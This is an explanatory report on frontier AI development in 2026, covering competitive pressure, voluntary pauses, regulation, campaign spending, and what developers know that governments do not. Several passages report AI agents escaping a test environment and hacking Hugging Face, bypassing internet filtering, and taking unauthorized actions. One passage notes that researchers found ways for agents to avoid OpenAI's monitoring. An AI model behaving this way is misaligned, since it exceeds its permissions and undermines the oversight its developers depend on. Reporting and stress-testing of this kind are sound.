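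Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from the others. But very strong competition can reduce safety spending by leaving the agencies with less profit to protect. Tsoy's main analysis has only one developer, so it can't show whether competition between developers has similar effects.

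Tsoy limits the model to smaller errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The market would probably do much worse with catastrophic risks. An agency that pays for a better-behaved chatbot gets the benefit itself, but if it paid a developer to lower the chance of a catastrophe, the agency's competitors would be just as safe without paying anything. Customers therefore face much the same problem that the hazard externality creates for developers. They also have little influence over accidents that happen during training, before there is a product to buy.

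### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. This "race to the top" is part of the company's case for building frontier AI at all. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can use them, and tries to make responsible behaviour attractive to the people all the developers want to hire.

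Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei also cited constitutional AI, which trains models to follow a written set of principles, and Anthropic's decision to delay its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

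Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can more easily get others to follow its example, but being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this tradeoff is a bad one, because when Anthropic races to build superintelligence so that it can set an example, it pushes its rivals to compete on both. That might be acceptable if the example were good enough, but Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example without leading, though less effectively, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

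The two disagree mainly about how safe a careful developer can make AI. If good engineering can make the danger very small, as Amodei believes, spreading it is worth some acceleration. Otherwise, the acceleration does more harm than the developer's example does good. Amodei's evidence for the strategy is mostly his own first-hand account, he has a large interest in the strategy, and the evidence concerns practices that rivals can copy with fairly little disadvantage. A rival can adopt a published training method and keep its place in the race, but if it copies a slowdown, it may lose that place to a third company that doesn't.

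### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed down several times in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. More pauses and delays followed.

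| Developer and announcement | What stopped | How long | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a coming model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks |
| Anthropic, by September 2 | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
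| OpenAI, September 25 | Training and evaluation of its newest models, and their use with tools | September 20 to October 1 | An agent got past limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Risk of unauthorized behaviour |
| Anthropic, November 30 | Start of training for its next frontier model | At least six weeks | No incident; a higher standard of safety |

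During its August pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller training runs. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify them. It did report that monitoring uses additional computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. That expense continues after a pause ends and could matter more than the two lost weeks.

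The August pause had no obvious commercial cost. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for the model was so heavy. A developer short of computing power may lose less by pausing, since it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists a shortage of computing power among the cynical explanations for the slowdown, along with a wish to cut spending before selling shares and an attempt to shut out smaller rivals. Developers with these motives may also truly fear what the models might do.

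OpenAI's September pause began after an agent on an information-gathering task found a gap in its internet filtering and used it to reach an outside chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that an automatic alert went off within 15 minutes and that OpenAI decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one. At least part of what OpenAI had spent on that run was therefore wasted. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies use OpenAI's models kept running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives October 1 as the end of the pause.

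OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra affected a product more directly. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes a statement from the company's head of safety systems that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no accident forced it. The company postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November to January, mainly to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and other safety projects.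 Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half the lead of a company three months ahead. But Anthropic was better able than most to absorb the delay. It already led Artificial Analysis's index, and its share offering had raised $81 billion less than two weeks before, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

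Outsiders also can't easily tell how much work the delay displaced. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be an enormous risk, because an employee would probably expose it. The reassignment of staff makes a fake less likely, but outsiders can't be sure without access to Anthropic's training schedule.

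### Did rivals follow?

Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's August pause by saying that it didn't need one, because its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for it (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the incidents behind it involved Claude Mythos 5, which had taken unauthorized actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Each company seems to have been reacting to its own accidents more than to its rival's pause.

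That makes the summer pauses weak evidence for the kind of cooperation that Fudenberg and Koh describe. A company whose agents break into another firm's computers has good reasons to stop and fix the problem even if it has no competitors. Nolan does see some rivalry over safety, with each company trying to look more attentive to it than the other without slowing down so much that customers leave. This is roughly what the race to the top predicts, but the fear of losing customers limits how far such competition can go.

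A better test would be whether a developer slowed down without an accident forcing it to, and a rival then did the same. Anthropic's November delay met the first condition. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both spoke in favour of shared limits, but the statements collected in *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) include no matching delay. After only a few days, it is too early to conclude that none will come. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. Such a pause would have been difficult to agree on and might have raised problems under competition law.

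A developer can reduce risk by slowing down even if no other developer follows. In Gan's model, one of three developers acting alone achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would. But that developer bears the whole burden of the reduction, so it has reason to keep the slowdown short.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have written policies on when they will hold a model back. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main danger levels. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Fortune reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing when a model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so the company was partly keeping a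 commitment when it paused in August.

The same policy lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to remain more protective than that developer. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a similar clause. If another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

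These clauses have a reasonable purpose, because a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may lose its influence without making anyone much safer. A conditional promise can even support restraint if each company knows that its own carelessness will release the others from their promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of racing keeps both firms pacing in much the same way.

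The clauses are weak deterrents, however. Under OpenAI's clause, the company only "may" respond, so a rival can't be sure what will happen. The clause also applies only after a release, when the rival may already have been using a dangerous model internally for months. Its standard is relative, so if every developer promises only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, a single reckless release can lower the standard for the whole industry. The argument about adding little to the total risk has a similar flaw, because several developers can make it at once, each pointing to the others.

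The policies also change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, and that some of its investors wanted Amodei to talk less about the dangers of AI. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still treated the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's safety rules, but by August OpenAI was planning a revision. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Such a rule would make a pause depend on evidence about the developer's own model, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

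The companies' actions in 2026 didn't closely match their promises. Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after loosening its commitment to pause, while OpenAI kept its commitment in August and launched GPT-6 Astra within a few weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Amodei, whose company had gone furthest voluntarily, wanted Congress to write the limits into law because nothing else would make every developer comply.

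## Why governments hesitate to impose limits

By late 2026 several leading developers were asking for a law that would bind them all, but Congress had not passed one. One reason is that governments also compete with each other. A country or state that limits its own AI industry risks losing investment and tax revenue to a rival. Another is that the industry funds election campaigns.

### Economic dependence

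*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would differ without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output.

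| Scenario in Furman's simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre boom alone, so far | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data-centre boom and rise in share prices, so far | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data-centre boom continues at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data-centre boom grows by a further 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

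Furman considers the rise in share prices more important than the construction, because people whose investments have risen spend more. Seven companies produced roughly two fifths of the American stock market's gain since ChatGPT came out in 2022. If the construction stopped and the AI gains in the stock market disappeared, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would hurt but fall well short of a recession.

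Furman presents this as one model's result, and the way companies pay for data centres raises the worry that a sudden stop would do more damage. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. The companies increasingly fill the gap with leases, joint ventures and private loans, which make it harder to see who would lose money if demand fell short. Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* goes further than Furman, raising the possibility that the United States would be in a recession without data centres. Much of the disagreement is probably about imports, since the boom looks several times larger before they are subtracted.

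Politicians may care less about how limits would eventually affect GDP than about how share prices would react the next morning. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that after the heads of four leading developers endorsed slower development on a Saturday in September 2026, markets around the world dipped on the Monday.

Anthropic's share offering then gave many more people a stake in the industry. The company raised a record $81.3 billion on November 19 (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Nine days earlier, The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) had reported that investors feared closer scrutiny after large Democratic gains in the midterm elections. Anthropic was then seeking a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion, but the final offer price implied about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed 17%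 above that price on the first day, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors seem to have thought either that strict limits were unlikely or that Anthropic would do well under them.

The economic argument is much stronger against some limits than others. A cap on computing power would directly reduce data centre construction. A two-month safety test before release would let developers keep using their data centres to serve customers. The wider economy would also lose little at first from a delay to the next model. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, finds that AI's effects on productivity and jobs still appear small. But share prices reflect the much larger effects investors expect later, so even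 a modest limit could lower prices if investors took it as a sign of stricter ones to come.

These figures show what a government would put at risk by imposing limits, but they don't show that any official rejected a particular limit to protect the economy.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors also spend money directly on politics, mainly through super PACs, which are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A widely repeated total of $250 million includes $170.5 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026).

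Donors gave more than the groups spent on those seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI developers, executives and investors at over $180 million by late September, including gifts to groups that don't have to name their donors. The centre, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, also says AI companies joined the rush to give millions to President Trump's inauguration. It treats the industry's later influence on policy as a return on the money, but the administration may have favoured light regulation anyway.

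The money came from two networks with opposite aims. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First favors stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

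The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Despite the greater spending on his side, Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted AI regulation.

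After that the industry became more cautious. By late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. That month OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The AI groups' largest spending on such a race was in South Carolina, where two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

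Campaign money can influence legislators without winning many elections. The cryptocurrency industry pioneered the method of building up a very large fund, attacking a few prominent opponents and supporting friendly candidates of both parties. Other legislators then know that they might be attacked too if they oppose the industry. Adverts funded by AI super PACs needn't mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

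This threat is weaker after November. Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished the elections with just over $20 million, and legislators have seen that its opponents can win. But public hostility to AI has not yet become support for limits on training. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. A politician could satisfy many of those voters by moving the data centre elsewhere, without slowing the race.

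### States and countries competing for the industry

California had the first serious chance to regulate frontier AI in the United States, because most of the leading developers are based there. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose models caused serious harm.

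OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in a public letter, arguing that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state and that the federal government should make such rules instead. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. That is a strong answer for a market as large as California, but developers might stop selling in a small state that tried the same thing.

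Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't require outside audits.

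The federal government then tried to stop states from going further. Congress could do this by passing a federal law that overrides state laws (pre-emption), but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order with a similar aim. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states, and asked for a proposal for a national law.

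An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's success depended on judges and Congress. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month. In November 2026 Leading the Future was still campaigning for national rules that would override state laws.

Whether federal pre-emption weakens restraint depends on what limits the national law sets. A federal limit on every developer would be a better common rule than fifty different state laws, and some developers that want regulation would prefer it for that reason. But if Congress overrides state laws without setting its own limits, developers have fewer obligations than before.

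The European Union has gone furthest in writing binding rules, but it has also delayed some of them. Its AI Act took effect in stages from 2024, and rules for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of these until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery until August 2028. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on those dates in May 2026.

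The Commission presented the delay to the high-risk rules as part of a wider effort to make European companies more competitive, but another reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The delay didn't change the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Europe's hesitation therefore suggests concern for the companies that use AI more than a retreat from regulating the few that develop it.

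### The China argument

The reason American officials give most often for avoiding limits is that the federal government can override the states but not China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that investors and technologists answered the September calls for a slowdown by warning that it would let adversaries without the same concerns catch up. They included David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council. Trump's version of the argument leaves some room for regulation. According to Reuters, he said in early November "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

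The argument against government limits resembles a developer's reason for not slowing down alone. If the United States limits its developers while China continues at full speed, the United States gives up part of its lead and removes only part of the danger. But a country with a six-month lead can delay its next models by six weeks and still be ahead.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down any further. Amodei also suggests that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail by only six to seven months in cyberattack and defence skills. If that gap is a fair measure of the lead,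 slowing down within democracies couldn't provide even one extra year. The rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that slowed Chinese developers.

The lead might last longer than this simple subtraction suggests. Chinese developers learn from American products and research, so they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. But a follower that has nearly caught up depends less on copying, and an American slowdown could give Chinese developers time to recruit customers and improve their models. Nobody has tested how these effects combine.

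China also restrains its own companies to some extent. Since 2023 it has required developers to pass a security assessment and register before they release chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion. These rules mostly control content and don't limit how fast a developer may improve a model. Official language has recently become more like that of American safety researchers. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. That month China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI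 system.

In September, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. The *Qiushi* essay makes that harder to defend, although it doesn't limit training and may serve partly to make China look responsible abroad. It also weakens the claim that China would refuse any agreement. The American government could ask China whether it would accept one, and Amodei's plan ends with such an attempt at global coordination.

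Chinese models also make restraint harder inside the United States. Some American companies use them because they are cheap, are easy to customize, and reduce dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic. If American developers slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, Washington might have to restrict Chinese models to make the slowdown effective. Olson expects that many American businesses would resist. The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft have spoken in favour of open-weight models, so the opponents would include some of the largest companies in the country.

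### The developers' requests in 2026

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down automated AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

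Amodei went further on September 12 and called for a slower pace now. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which Amodei feared could outpace efforts to understand and control them. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

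Amodei dismissed earlier proposals for a pause, including a 2023 open letter, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In the new plan, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on speed, and those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

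The heads of three rival developers responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing, and announced that his company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

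President Trump at first dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity, calling them a "hoax" on September 14, according to the Associated Press. Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar. On September 29 the developers signed the White House Accord, promising to police themselves.

President Trump's tone changed somewhat in the autumn. On October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the *Washington Examiner* reported. The remark about guardrails followed in November. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while also saying that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. The administration was willing to act against a developer in some circumstances, and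 in June it had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But it declined to support a general limit on all developers.

On November 30 the developers again called for limits. Amodei asked Congress for a law requiring audits and granting the power to block dangerous training runs and releases. The same day, Altman and Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and for developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. VandeHei and Allen noted that there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

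### The charge of regulatory capture

On November 30 Sacks gave one reason for declining, calling Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture (rules that end up serving the companies they regulate). He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but the many small companies that build custom models can't. If complying with a law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.02% of the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $40 million.

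A slowdown might also protect the leading developers by keeping their rivals behind them. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both made this point, according to Olson. *The Little Tech Agenda*, a 2024 essay by Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, described bad government policy as the greatest threat to start-ups. Horowitz's firm invests in such start-ups, so the people who accuse the developers of self-interest often also have money at stake.

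Other critics suspect the developers' motives but want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, because it would require rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already has. Karpf points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's share offering, and would rather see existing regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold developers liable for the harm they cause. The writer Cory Doctorow has argued for years that warnings about all-powerful AI distract from the harm existing products do and serve as advertising for the companies that sell them. Karpf's and Doctorow's arguments support the government writing its own rules, whereas Sacks argues for having very few.

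A law can address the fixed-cost problem by exempting small developers. SB 1047 did this with its $100 million threshold, and a custom model that a company adapts for its own staff would have been far below it. But a small model that anyone can download and modify may also be dangerous, which was Newsom's stated reason for vetoing the bill. Legislators must therefore choose between burdening small companies and leaving some of the risk uncovered. However, a developer that asks for a high threshold is at least not asking to burden its smallest competitors.

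The worry that limits freeze the leader's advantage applies to some kinds of limit more than others. Suppose the leading model scores 60 on some test and its closest rival scores 50. If a law halves everyone's rate of improvement, the gap stays at about 10 points, provided both would otherwise have improved equally fast. If the law instead forbids any model above 62 until its developer can show that it is safe, the rival can keep improving until it is nearly level. The leader would lose most of its advantage unless it was also the first to prove that its safeguards worked, so it gives up more by supporting a cap than by supporting a slowdown.

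The developers' defenders can also point out that self-interest doesn't make a warning false. The technology investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business in the long term. Most useful safety rules are easier for some companies to meet than others. People want cars to have brakes, even though a rule requiring them favours the manufacturer that already makes good ones.

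In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. This test is too strict, because the commitment problem would lead even sincere developers to ask for a law and keep racing until it passes. Insincere developers would do the same, so this behavior doesn't show whether a developer is sincere.

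Voluntary sacrifices are better evidence of a developer's caution than statements, because a developer that only wanted to look responsible would avoid expensive ones. In mid-September TechRadar complained that no company had named an upcoming frontier model that it would delay because of its new caution. Within two weeks OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's decision not to sell shares in 2026 may have been another sacrifice, but it could have had other reasons. The delays are some evidence that the developers' caution was sincere, but they were short, and both companies kept competing.

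A government could learn more about why developers support regulation by proposing a law without the parts that benefit them. The law could exempt small companies, have the government choose and pay the evaluators, and set a limit that lets rivals catch up with the leader. A developer that mainly feared the technology would still have reason to support this law, but one that mainly wanted protection from competition would probably object. Records of what company lobbyists say in private about specific bills would also help show developers' motives.

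OpenAI's record on regulation is mixed. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should make the rules, and two years later its leaders asked for shared limits. One of those who signed the request, Greg Brockman, had earlier helped to fund Leading the Future, a political network that campaigns for light regulation. The two positions are compatible if Brockman wants a strict national law and no state laws. The network's candidates and the bills they vote for in the new Congress will give a better idea of whether its donors want such a law.

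## What developers know that governments do not

Before a government could set a limit on frontier AI, it would have to find out what developers already had. Developers know more about their models and plans than governments do. Officials may not know what a developer's internal models can do, and they usually know even less about how the developer trains those models and what work it gives them. Even officials who get this information may lack the staff or computing power to judge it.

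Outsiders rarely learn about developers' internal models, but Anthropic disclosed in its 186-page risk report of August 2026 that it had built one more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Anthropic publishes such a report every three to six months. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he found a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. He thinks well of Anthropic for that, presuming that it didn't silently leave out the worst. Amodei concedes in his September essay that Anthropic's people are "still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

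Training and internal use are harder to see into, sometimes even for the developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that in 2026 one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI has since started to monitor those runs for its most capable models. Before that change, a government official with all of OpenAI's monitoring results would still have missed whatever happened in the unmonitored runs.

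### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed outside study of a developer's progress so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before, and how much of the increase comes from AI doing AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company between August 12 and October 29, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

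METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Current speed as a multiple of the earlier one |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2; METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
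| Benchmark index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1–2.9 |
| Benchmark index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone are consistent with almost no acceleration. The benchmarks also include only tasks with clear answers.

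METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagree about that share. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treats as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the chips to run it.

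Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could argue that capabilities had jumped once, with Mythos, and that the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed. Scores from the internal models make a lasting change in the rate more plausible. An official who relied on public products could therefore reasonably have believed that progress was continuing at about the same rate as before.

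Anthropic also told the public less than it told METR. In its August report, the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy treats a doubling of progress, plausibly due to AI, as a threshold. The private version of the report, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

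METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public sentence in August was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about it. A government deciding whether to act would most want to know both.

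The correction also took time. METR published its review on November 5, sixteen weeks after July 15. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it used to make in about seven months.

Anthropic also warned investors in early November, when the filing for its share offering stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). An amended filing on November 10 stated that Anthropic had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Securities law requires a company to warn buyers of its shares about material risks. A developer that stays private, as OpenAI chose to do in 2026, does not have to make such a filing.

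### What the redactions hid

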